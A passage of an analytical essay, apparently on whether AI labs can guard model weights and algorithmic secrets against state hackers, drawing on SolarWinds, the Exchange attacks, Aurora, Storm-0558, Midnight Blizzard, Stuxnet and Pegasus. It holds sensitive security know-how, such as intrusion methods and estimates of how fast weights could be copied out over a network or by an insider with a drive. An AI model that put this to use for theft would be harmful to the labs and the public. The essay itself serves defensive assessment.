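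The hackers stole software that FireEye uses to imitate attackers when it tests its customers' security. The loss mattered for a security firm, but it was limited. None of the tools contained a zero-day. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures, and by February 2021 it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools. FireEye staff carried out more than 600 such tests a year, so many of them presumably had access to the tools.

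The hackers read source code at Microsoft. Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021), a Reuters story, says that this included "closely guarded" code for how Microsoft's programs check users' identities. Smith, however, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that every Microsoft employee could see the company's source code and that it was "not considered to be a particular secret". Smith had reason to play down the loss, but the number of people with access is a matter of fact, and code that every employee can read is not closely guarded. He added that Microsoft's security design assumes outsiders will sometimes see the code. He also said that fewer people might have access in future, since the company's lobbyists did not need it.

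SolarWinds itself may have lost more than either of them. It found that the hackers had created files that probably contained the source code of Orion and other products. They had also moved files to a machine that the company believes they meant to use to take data out of its network. The company could not determine what the files contained.

At most other victims, the hackers were after email and documents, and outsiders do not know what they got. Nevo pointed out that governments keep such losses secret and companies tend to play them down, so the hackers may have stolen something far better protected than Microsoft's source code. But no public account of the operation describes the theft of an asset that the victim had restricted to a handful of people and defended as its most valuable possession. SolarWinds therefore does not show that a state could steal a lab's best-guarded files.

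The SolarWinds compromise is a closer match for the theft of algorithmic secrets. An AI lab's research documents and training code are small, many employees need them, and much of the discussion about them happens by email. Hackers with the access that the SolarWinds hackers had at Microsoft or FireEye could plausibly have taken a good deal of this material unnoticed.

Model weights would have been harder to steal this way. A thief who spent three hours a week in the network, as the hackers sometimes did at FireEye, and copied data at 10 megabits a second would get about 13.5 gigabytes a week. At that rate, one terabyte would take almost a year and a half. Staying longer or using a faster connection would speed up the theft but make it easier to notice.

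Sabotage looks easier than theft. Mandia told the senators that disrupting the victims' networks would have taken less work than the hackers' careful theft, and GAO agrees that they could have been far more destructive. Another part of the Russian government had already carried out sabotage through a supplier in June 2017, when it put malicious code into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. The attack, known as NotPetya, damaged 10% of Ukraine's computers, and Smith said it took cash machines and television stations out of service. Spoiling a lab's training run without anyone realising would be harder than wiping its computers.

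### Could the victims have stopped it?

Warner told the hearing that if a leading state "sends their A team against almost any ordinary company", it will probably get in. Ramakrishna said outside experts thought it difficult for "any enterprise" to defend itself against a state using all its resources. The evidence supports Warner's statement about ordinary companies. Ramakrishna's comes close to the claim that no private company could resist, and it also suited SolarWinds, whose customers had just been hacked through its product. Mandia acknowledged this incentive, saying that when the government publicly blames a state for a breach, it "takes the wind out of the sails" of lawsuits against the victim.

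Senator Ron Wyden disputed the idea that nobody could have done anything. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, had told him that it had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the hackers. Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion did not need internet access to do its job. Any customer could have taken this precaution at very little cost.

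Wyden then asked whether firewalls, which control what traffic may enter and leave a network, would have offered some protection. The security executives doubted it. Mandia said that a firewall had never stopped one of FireEye's test attacks, and Kurtz said that every company whose breach CrowdStrike had investigated already had one. They were right that firewalls don't keep skilled attackers out, but Wyden's example was only about cutting one powerful server off from the internet, which did defeat this backdoor. FireEye's Orion server must have had an internet connection for the backdoor to work, so even a first-rate security firm had left a simple gap.

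Closing the supplier route would not have kept the SVR away for good. Mandia said that the group had been active for more than a decade, always finds another way in and returns for the same kinds of information. The most common alternative he was seeing was password spraying, in which attackers try a common or previously leaked password on many accounts. Smith offered to bet that among 1,000 people in Green Bay, Wisconsin, at least one would have "gopackgo", a cheer for the local football team, as a password. Breaches of this kind show that states use simple methods when they work, but they are weak evidence about a company that has already ruled those methods out.

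SolarWinds was not an especially hard target. After the attack, it put stronger security software on its machines, enforced two-step login more strictly and began building each product in three separate environments with different credentials, so that it could compare the results. An intruder would now have to corrupt all three builds in the same way without being noticed in any of them. These measures address the method the hackers used, and some were standard practice long before 2020.

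Opinions differed on how advanced the operation was. In *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, Kurtz (2021) called it notable for its scope and sophistication but said his company had observed its techniques for years. Smith stressed its size, saying he knew of no larger operation. Microsoft's engineers had estimated the number of intrusions and the work behind each one, and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had taken part. This estimate came from one victim, and the strongest check Smith offered was that nobody he had asked thought it was wrong.

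If the estimate is right, the SolarWinds operation had about as many staff as RAND assigns to an OC5 operation, the most capable category on its scale. But the hackers spread their effort over about 109 known victims, an average of roughly nine engineers for each. FireEye and Microsoft therefore did not face 1,000 people working only against them, though a lab that was a state's first priority might.

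An attacker who needs to copy one file once might also be less cautious than the SolarWinds hackers, because being caught the next day would not undo the theft. Mandia thought that the SolarWinds hackers cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission, and that they vanished as soon as a victim could detect them. That caution suits spies who hope to read the same mailboxes for years.

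## What do the Microsoft Exchange attacks and the break-ins at Microsoft and Google show?

On 2 March 2021, less than three months after FireEye exposed the SolarWinds campaign, Microsoft announced that other hackers were breaking into its customers' email. It named them Hafnium and said with high confidence that the group was state-sponsored and operated from China. The victims used Exchange Server, an email program that organisations install and run on their own machines. Microsoft (2021) said the attacks did not affect Exchange Online, the version it runs for customers in its own data centres.

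In the Exchange attacks, Chinese hackers broke into the networks of Microsoft's customers, not Microsoft's own, so the attacks are not strong evidence of how well a rich technology company can defend itself. They show that a Microsoft product had serious flaws, which left thousands of organisations open to anyone who knew about them. The evidence about how well Microsoft and Google protect themselves is in three other cases, from 2010, 2023 and 2024.

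### The Exchange Server attacks of 2021

Hafnium combined four flaws. The first let an outsider send requests that the server treated as its own, so the hackers needed no password. The others let them write files anywhere on the server and run code with full control of it. The Slovak security company ESET concluded that together the flaws let an attacker take over any Exchange server they could reach over the internet. The hackers then left a *web shell*, a small hidden program that let them come back and give the server commands. They also copied out mailboxes.

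The flaws were zero-days, so prompt updating could not have protected the first victims. According to ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), a researcher reported the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January, but another security firm had evidence of hackers using them on 3 January. iTnews' *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States* dates the start of the campaign to late 2020. Microsoft released a fix eight weeks after the researcher's report.

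In the three days before Microsoft released the update, at least four more hacking groups started using the flaws. Hackers often learn about a flaw by studying the update that fixes it, but these groups couldn't have done that, and ESET did not know how they got the method. The day after the release, many more groups began scanning the internet for servers that had not installed the update. ESET counted more than ten groups in all. All but one were spying groups, and the other wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Ransomware criminals soon joined in, according to the trade publication EC MEA.

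So a secret flaw in a common product may be available to several states at once. A late update may not be enough, because it fixes the flaw without removing an intruder who is already inside. Microsoft warned in *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) that attackers had probably established some of their footholds for later use.

The published counts of victims differ a lot, partly because they measure different things:

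- ESET found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, but it could only see machines that ran its products.
- A Dutch institute found 46,000 servers without the fix a week after its release, according to Vumetric's *More hacking groups join Microsoft Exchange attack frenzy* (2021). These were open to attack, but hackers had not necessarily entered them.
- Security experts estimated that hackers might have got into the email of more than 30,000 American organisations, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Exchange flaws now being used by hackers around the world* reported at the time.
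- The FBI now says that Hafnium compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. That figure comes from Help Net Security's *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research* (2026).

The FBI's figure may be lower than the early estimate because it covers only one group, or because the early estimate was too high. American authorities also say the hackers targeted more than 60,000 organisations, according to Regeneración's *Hacker Xu extraditado a EEUU por ciberataques para China* (2026). If so, they got into about one in five. I would not read this as a one in five chance of breaking into a well-defended target, since most of the 60,000 were presumably ordinary organisations and nobody has explained why the rest were not breached.

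The people behind the campaign may not have been China's best hackers. American prosecutors say that Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited in April 2026, hacked for a Shanghai company under the direction of China's Ministry of State Security. His co-defendant Zhang Yu is still at large, and in October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker*). Officials describe a network of contractors who broke into whatever they could and sold what they stole, much of it to other buyers because the Chinese government had no interest in it. On RAND's scale, this looks far short of an OC5 operation aimed at one target.

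Customers could have protected themselves by keeping Exchange off the open internet. ESET advised this for complicated programs like Exchange, because nobody can install updates fast enough once mass attacks begin. The Internal Revenue Service had avoided the SolarWinds backdoor with the same precaution. Customers could also have moved their email to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had seen Hafnium probe customers' cloud accounts in other campaigns, often without success. But an organisation that moves to the cloud depends on the cloud company's own security, and states have got past that too.

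### Google and Operation Aurora

Google's *A new approach to China* (January 2010) disclosed an attack that the company had detected in mid-December 2009. Hackers working from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, became famous partly because victims rarely disclosed such attacks.

The Washington Times (2010) reported that the hackers got in through a flaw in Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, and had been attacking 20 to 30 technology firms since the previous summer. In its statement, Google did not say when they entered its network, so they could have been there for anywhere from days to about six months.

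Google believed that one of the attackers' main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed. They reached two accounts and saw only information such as the date the account was created and the subject lines of messages. This is one of the few public cases where a state seems to have broken into a company's network without getting what it most wanted, but the evidence is Google's own report from a few weeks after it discovered the break-in.

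Google also found that somebody had been routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of other people who campaigned for human rights in China. They got in without breaking into Google, probably by tricking the users or infecting their computers. Google didn't say whether the same hackers were responsible. Either way, the case shows how an attacker can get around a well-protected company by going after the people who use its service.

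The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the best description of what the Aurora hackers were looking for and how Google responded. The Board was a panel of American officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks. It reports that the hackers wanted to find the source code for account logins, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the cryptographic keys behind it. With those, hackers can pose as any user.

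Google changed a lot after the attack:

- It stopped trusting machines just because they were on its own network, an approach known as Zero Trust.
- It introduced login devices that employees must physically have, so a stolen password is not enough.
- It began to record most login tokens in a database when it issues them. A forged token fails because it isn't in the database, even if the forger has a genuine key.
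- It automated the replacement of keys where it could, and shortened the life of tokens that it does not record.

These measures go well beyond ordinary good practice in 2009. The industry standard behind the login devices did not exist yet, and no update was available for the browser flaw. So I doubt that ordinary good practice would have kept the hackers out of Google, though it might have limited what they could reach.

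The Cyber Safety Review Board says that hackers whom the industry links to Aurora later broke into the security company RSA and Microsoft. In the 2011 RSA break-in, they stole the secret keys behind login codes that tens of millions of people used. The Board describes no second break-in at Google, but this is limited evidence that the changes worked, because the Board was investigating Microsoft and companies do not disclose everything.

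Google has had at least one reported theft since then. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites the 2024 arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from the company in 2022 and 2023. The accused man worked at Google, and most of the company's changes after Aurora were designed to stop outsiders from posing as employees.

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals through Microsoft's cloud. They got into the accounts of the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, including some from people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

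Storm-0558's method resembled that of the SolarWinds hackers at FireEye, who stole the certificates that authenticate FireEye's employees. But Storm-0558 had a key that belonged to Microsoft, and by combining it with a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that several mistakes had made this possible. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys that were still valid. The key should never have worked for government or business mailboxes, but some of Microsoft's software did not check which kind of key had signed a token. Microsoft also had no system to detect tokens it had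 not issued.

The State Department noticed the intrusion after about a month. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar program read its mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team looked into this one and called Microsoft. The rule depended on a detailed log available only to customers who paid Microsoft for a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that hackers had been in its email, and logs later showed they had been there since at least 6 June.

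Nobody knows how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, including an insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the hackers had probably found the key in a file that one of its systems saved during a crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but took six months to correct the statement.

Microsoft does know about an earlier intrusion. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks and gave an engineer there access to its corporate network from a laptop that Storm-0558 had already compromised. The hackers used that access to get into Microsoft between April and August 2021 and look for information on its login systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but can't prove it. If they are, the hackers may have had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. If Microsoft had retired the key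 in March 2021 as planned, it would have been useless by the time they got in.

I think this is the most important of the large-company cases for the argument about AI labs. A state got hold of a signing key, which is the sort of thing a cloud company should guard most closely. Critics of the SolarWinds comparison can't object here that the hackers mostly took email and code that many employees could see.

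However, a key is tiny and quick to copy, so in this respect it is more like an algorithmic secret than a lab's weights.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Other cloud companies already had the protections that Microsoft lacked, so this conclusion rests on more than hindsight. Amazon's system signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that one action. Oracle gives each customer separate keys, so a stolen key would expose only one customer. Each measure the Board recommended was already in use at one or more major providers.

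But most of these measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, and wouldn't necessarily stop the theft. Replacing keys every month can make last month's stolen key worthless, but a lab can't disable a stolen copy of its weights. The Board also thought that Microsoft had stored the key too carelessly, but since nobody knows how it was stolen, we can't tell whether better storage would have prevented the theft. So I think the Board showed that the reading of the emails was preventable, but only that the theft of the key probably was.

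### The executives' email

In early November 2023, Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Later that month, Russian hackers got into its corporate network by guessing a password. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, belong to the SVR, the agency behind the SolarWinds hack.

The hackers got into an old test account that had no second login step. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that, to avoid setting off alarms, they tried only a few passwords on a few accounts and used ordinary home internet connections. They then found an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to give applications of their own permission to read mailboxes.

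Microsoft detected the Midnight Blizzard hackers on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after they got in (Microsoft, 2024). They had read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, initially looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft later said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems (ITPro, *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*).

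Ordinary good practice would probably have stopped this attack, or at least blocked this way in. In *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) called the incident "nutty" and asked how a test account could have access to executives' email, and why it had no two-factor login. Microsoft said its current rules would require two-factor login if a team set up the same test system today. It had not applied those rules to the existing system.

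The hackers got in with a simple method, so this incident is not evidence that the SVR would have found another way in if Microsoft had protected the account. It might have, since it had shown with SolarWinds that it can do much more sophisticated things.

### Are these companies the best defenders?

Microsoft and Google have more money and more security staff than nearly anyone else, so the break-ins there look like a warning to much smaller AI companies. Aschenbrenner takes Microsoft's record as a reason to think that AI labs cannot protect themselves without the government.

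I think the Microsoft case is good evidence that companies do not resist states, but much weaker evidence that no company could. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Microsoft was behind its competitors on the protections that failed. The case shows that a very rich company can neglect its security for years, but not what would happen to a company that tried as hard as possible to protect itself.

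Pessimists can reasonably reply that investigators nearly always find an avoidable mistake after a break-in, and that any organisation with enough people and machines will always be making some. If hackers need only one, it doesn't help much that each mistake was avoidable. Nevo has a similar worry about the number of different attacks.

I agree that this is a problem for any large company, but the better designs at Amazon and Oracle account for it by limiting how much an attacker gains from a single mistake. The main weakness in the optimists' case is that we don't know how hard Storm-0558 tried to get into Amazon and Oracle. They may have better security, or Microsoft may have been the more attractive target, since so much of the American government uses its email.

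Microsoft is also unusually hard to defend. It has more than a billion customers and a consumer login system that is over 20 years old, and it regularly buys other companies, which may come with compromised laptops. An AI lab has less of this to protect, but it also has much less experience of being attacked by states, and it probably relies on a big cloud company for at least some of its computers.

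Google is a better example of a company that tried hard. Aschenbrenner lists its protection of customer data among the practices that would help labs against ordinary espionage. Public evidence doesn't show whether such protection would be enough against a state's top-priority effort, because Aurora was an attack on Google's old defences and there is no public evidence of an all-out state attack on the new ones.

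I worry more about how hard it seems to be for a company to keep caring about security. In 2002 Bill Gates told everyone at Microsoft to choose fixing security problems over adding features when they couldn't do both. The Board quoted his email and concluded that the company had drifted away from that priority. Aurora showed in 2009 that hackers were after login systems, and the other major providers redesigned theirs in response, but Microsoft still had not done enough in 2023.

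Microsoft may now be doing better. Joyce (2024), who sat on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its basic security, but that effort came after a series of public humiliations. A lab racing its competitors to release the next model faces the same choice between features and security, and it might not get a second chance if it loses its weights in the first breach.

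## What do Stuxnet and Pegasus show about isolated networks and personal devices?

Keeping servers off the internet would have protected many victims of the SolarWinds and Exchange attacks, and a lab could do the same with the machines that hold its weights. People who doubt that this would be enough usually cite Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at a plant whose control computers probably had no internet connection. Pegasus is another reason for doubt, because governments can buy it to take over phones, and people who work on an isolated network still carry phones.

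### The target at Natanz

Natanz is a plant in central Iran that enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall metal cylinders that turn about a thousand times a second. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at much higher enrichment, be used in a bomb. Aschenbrenner describes the target as an atomic weapons programme in his list of feats, but Iran has always denied having one. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together, though neither government has formally admitted it.

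The fullest public analyses of Stuxnet come from the American security company Symantec, which took the code apart in 2010 and 2011, and from *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial equipment, combined analysis of the code with what outsiders could learn about the plant. For example, Iranian television had shown the control-room screens clearly enough for him to work out how the centrifuges were arranged.

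Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and they broke constantly. Iran coped by building replacements faster than the machines failed. When one began to shake, the control system closed the valves around it and the others kept running. So an engineer who saw more failures than usual had no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

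The attackers had to know the plant extremely well. Their code did its damage only when it found certain models of controller (a small industrial computer that runs machinery) connected to certain makes of motor equipment, one of them Iranian. Langner concludes that they must have tested it on a working set of the same centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would have behaved differently. A thief copying a file needs to know where it is and how to reach it, but far less about how the victim's machinery works.

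### Crossing the air gap

Engineers program such controllers from ordinary Windows laptops, which they often carry to the machine and plug in. Symantec described how Stuxnet could have used this habit, and labelled its account as speculation. The attackers would first infect the computer of a contractor or an insider, perhaps with a USB stick. Stuxnet would then spread over the local network, searching for the laptops that engineers used on the controllers, and would reach one of them on another USB stick. Since it would probably be unable to contact its makers from there, it had to carry everything it needed for the sabotage.

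Symantec had better evidence about where the program started, because every copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, the company traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected one of the five in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010. At another, someone plugged the same infected USB stick into three computers.

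Langner thinks the attackers reached Natanz through its contractors, whose laptops were much less secure than the plant. The contractors eventually took these laptops inside and connected them to the most important systems, "unchallenged by any guards". The same contractors worked for other clients, which also explains how Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers around the world.

DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that an attacker can get physical access by befriending someone at a party, getting that person to let them into the building when they shouldn't, and plugging in a USB stick. According to Langner, the people behind Stuxnet needed only to infect the devices of people who already had a reason to visit, so they didn't have to enter the building or befriend anyone who worked there.

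Journalists have reported that the attackers also recruited an insider. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, had recruited an Iranian engineer. According to their story, he got into Natanz in 2007 by posing as a mechanic, supplied information about the plant, and helped deliver the code. In 2024 Modderkolk reported in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that the man was Dutch, and that the code had entered the plant with water pumps he installed. Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, and they identify the man differently.

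The code fits the idea that the attackers once had someone inside. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a version in circulation by November 2007. It spread only through project files for the controllers, so somebody had to bring an infected file to the right laptop. The 2009 version spread by itself, and Langner infers that the attackers may have lost direct access to the people who worked on the machines. The Dutchman named in 2024 died in January 2009, a few months before the first self-spreading version that Symantec found, though this could be a coincidence.

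Which defenses work depends on whether the people who carried the malware in knew what they were doing. Background checks might catch a recruited spy, but not an honest contractor with an infected laptop. A ban on connecting outside laptops would stop the contractor but only inconvenience the spy.

Stuxnet is therefore strong evidence that an air gap alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence against a gap whose owners control what crosses it. Natanz seems to have let visitors plug their own computers into the equipment it most needed to protect, so the attackers did not have to get past a strict inspection of laptops and disks. Langner would answer that nearly every industrial or military site depends on contractors, many of whom are bad at computer security. An isolated AI cluster would also need repairs and software updates, and DasSarma pointed out that anything a secure facility copies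 in from outside might contain a hidden flaw.

### What the code did to the centrifuges

Stuxnet contained two attacks. The one in the 2007 version closed valves so that uranium gas flowed into the centrifuges but could not get out, which raised the pressure and strained the rotors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version targeted six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant. This could have damaged many machines without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious. Before the attack started, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control room.

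The 2009 version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed. A rotor vibrates, and may crack, each time it passes through certain speeds on the way up or down. The code first monitored the centrifuges for about 13 days to confirm that they were running normally. It then raised them from about 1,050 turns a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes and let them return to normal. About 27 days later, it slowed them to 2 turns a second and sped them up again, which took 50 minutes in all. It then alternated between the two kinds of run. If the code kept to this schedule, it interfered with any group of centrifuges for less than eight hours a year.

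Stuxnet's speed attack would have made the monitoring software show normal speeds during the sabotage, but Symantec and Langner disagree about how. Symantec says that Stuxnet recorded the normal speeds and sent them to the software. Langner says that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only in the valve attack. In the speed attack, he says, it suspended the controller's normal program, so the controller went on reporting the last speed it had stored. Popular accounts describe operators looking at false readings as the centrifuges broke, but Langner could not find the monitoring software in any footage of the control rooms, so it is not certain that anyone at Natanz was watching these figures.

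Nobody at the plant is known to have found the sabotage before outsiders found the program. Langner thinks staff could have heard a whole group of centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their protective headsets. In 2007, someone uploaded a copy of that year's version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, but nobody recognised it for six years. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, reported the newer version in June 2010, after it had been circulating for about a year.

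### How many centrifuges did Iran lose?

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, a figure based on regular counts by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the number installed had risen steadily to 8,692 by 16 November 2009, but that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 by 18 February 2010. The counts don't show why Iran disconnected them.

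In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that malicious software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. The next month the Institute for Science and International Security (2010), an American research group that follows nuclear programmes, suggested that Stuxnet might have been responsible for the trouble at Natanz in 2009. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) was stating as fact that Stuxnet had "led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges". Langner is more cautious, writing that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the trouble could in theory have had another cause.

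Even if Stuxnet destroyed all 1,000 centrifuges, that was about one in nine of those installed. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that Iran kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. Langner estimates that the operation delayed the Iranian programme by two years. He argues that the attackers held back on purpose, since sudden mass destruction would have exposed them and Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010.

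### Getting something out

Stuxnet is weaker evidence about theft, because the attackers only had to get a small program into the isolated network. The components Symantec lists for the March 2010 version total about 0.7 megabytes. A one-terabyte file of model weights is more than a million times as large, and a thief has to get it out of the network.

Spies do get data out of isolated networks. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools built to cross air gaps. All were for spying, and all used USB drives to carry data. *W32.Duqu*, a 2011 report by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere of Symantec, describes a spying program nearly identical to Stuxnet. Its makers were either the same people or others who had Stuxnet's source code.

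An air gap would not reliably protect algorithmic secrets, which fit easily on any USB stick. Weights are harder to take this way without a willing helper. A contractor who does not know that his stick is infected would probably notice if it were suddenly full, and many sticks are too small. An insider who meant to steal the weights could bring a portable drive and, at 100 megabytes a second, copy a terabyte in a little under three hours. So an insider is a bigger threat to weights on an isolated network than a program like Stuxnet, but the public evidence about Stuxnet does not show how often states manage to recruit insiders.

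### What NSO sells

NSO Group needs the Israeli defence ministry's permission to export Pegasus, and says it sells only to governments, for use against criminals and terrorists. Researchers and journalists have found Pegasus on the phones of many other people, including reporters, opposition politicians and human rights lawyers. Reuters reported in December 2021 that somebody had used NSO's software against the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees.

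At the 2025 trial of a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, a witness from NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, testified that between 2018 and 2020 a European government typically paid about $7 million to monitor 15 phones at once. That price, roughly $470,000 per phone, is within the budget of an OC4 operation on RAND's scale. A government with no skilled hackers of its own can also pay it.

### FORCEDENTRY

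The best-documented Pegasus attack is FORCEDENTRY, the zero-click exploit that DasSarma described without naming. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone in March 2021. That September, its researchers re-examined a backup of the phone and found the files that had delivered the attack. They sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. Citizen Lab believed that NSO's exploit had been in use since at least February, about seven months before the fix.

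Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, then explained the method. The attacker sent files that looked like short animations, which iMessage automatically opened to prepare them for display before the owner saw anything. The files were really documents in another format, and the phone's software for reading one old kind of compressed image had a flaw. That image format lets a file combine pieces of a picture through simple logical steps. The attackers strung together more than 70,000 of these steps to build the working computer that DasSarma described, and used it to run the next stage of the attack.

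Project Zero called FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits it had ever seen, and said NSO's abilities rivalled those that people had thought only a handful of states possessed. DasSarma attributed the attack to a state. A state may have chosen the target, but NSO, a company, built the tool. This means a lab has more governments to worry about, since a state that could never have invented FORCEDENTRY could still use it.

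In 2020 Apple added a protective layer called BlastDoor to iMessage to contain dangerous messages, but FORCEDENTRY got round it within a year. Apple is very rich and was trying to close this route, so the attack is better evidence against private companies' ability to defend themselves than the Twitter and Nvidia cases are.

### What a phone gives an attacker

Pegasus gives an attacker control of one phone. The attacker can read messages, including those in encrypted apps, because the phone decrypts them for its owner. They can also see photos and locations, and turn on the microphone. On a researcher's phone, this could reveal a good deal about a lab's unpublished methods, especially if the phone is in the room during meetings.

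Hacking a phone does not give the attacker access to the company's servers. The weights of a leading model are not on anyone's phone, and they would be slow to copy through one. To reach them, the attacker would have to use the phone to get into the company's systems, for example by reading login codes or approving a login request. Physical login devices like the ones Google adopted after Aurora make this harder.

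Cloud accounts are the most worrying route from a personal device to a lab's systems. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that NSO had told potential buyers its software could copy the login tokens on a phone and use them to collect the owner's data from the servers of Apple, Google, Microsoft and others. NSO denied promoting a tool for mass access to cloud services. Even if the software could do this, it would reach only the data that the phone's owner was allowed to see. That would be a serious problem for a lab that lets every researcher download weights through an ordinary account, but not for one that lets nobody do so from a phone.

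Most known victims of Pegasus are individuals whom a government wanted to watch, so the published cases provide little evidence about whether an attacker can use a phone to reach a company's best-guarded files. The closest public case involved different spyware. In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed that somebody had used another zero-click iMessage attack against several dozen of its employees, including managers. The attack combined four zero-days. Russia's security service blamed the NSA, but Kaspersky did not say who was responsible.

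Kaspersky found the spyware by noticing odd traffic from phones on its own office wireless network. It said the attack had not affected its business processes or customers' data, and that it did not believe it was the main target. As at FireEye and the State Department, the defenders missed the break-in but caught the intruders later. The oldest traces on the phones dated from 2019, so detection took about four years, which is easily long enough to lose an algorithmic secret.

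### Apple's answers

Apple first responded by fixing flaws as they were reported. This stopped FORCEDENTRY but not Pegasus. Citizen Lab found that NSO's customers had used at least three new zero-click attacks on iPhones in 2022. In September 2023 it found another, BLASTPASS, which worked against the latest version of Apple's software. A fix protects everyone who installs it, but a company with a large research staff can find another flaw, and no fix can take back what the attackers have already read.

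DasSarma thought that stopping FORCEDENTRY would require giving phones access to almost nothing, or not having phones, and that few large organisations could manage this. A few weeks after her interview came out, Apple announced Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who expect targeted attacks. It blocks most types of message attachments other than images, refuses FaceTime calls from strangers, and turns off some complex web features. This makes the phone less pleasant to use but gives an attacker far fewer ways into it.

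Lockdown Mode has performed well so far. Citizen Lab reported that one of the 2022 attacks had set off warnings on phones in Lockdown Mode, and that it had seen no case of that attack succeeding on them. It cautioned that NSO might since have learned to recognise such phones and avoid setting off the warnings. Apple and Citizen Lab also believed that Lockdown Mode would have stopped BLASTPASS. In March 2026, Apple told the news site TechCrunch that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device with the mode turned on.

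Apple can only know about attacks that somebody detects, and the best ones leave few traces. People who use Lockdown Mode may also be more careful in other ways, and NSO's customers can usually find an easier target. Still, nearly four years without a known failure is evidence against the view that private defences cannot withstand tools sold to governments. It is not evidence about OC5, because Apple's statement covers commercial spyware and a leading state would probably save its best methods for a few important targets.

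A lab could also copy this approach easily by requiring Lockdown Mode on staff phones, keeping phones out of sensitive meetings, or both. In September 2025 Apple introduced iPhones with processors that constantly check for improper use of memory, which is how most spyware gets in. Unlike these measures, this does not require owners to give anything up. It is too early to know how well it works against states.

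### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In May 2019, WhatsApp discovered that attackers were installing Pegasus through its calling feature. The attack worked even if the phone's owner did not answer the call, and it had targeted about 1,400 phones over roughly two weeks. WhatsApp fixed the flaw, told the people affected, and sued NSO that October.

The case took more than five years to reach a verdict. In December 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that NSO had broken American computer crime law. The following May a jury ordered it to pay about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO appealed.

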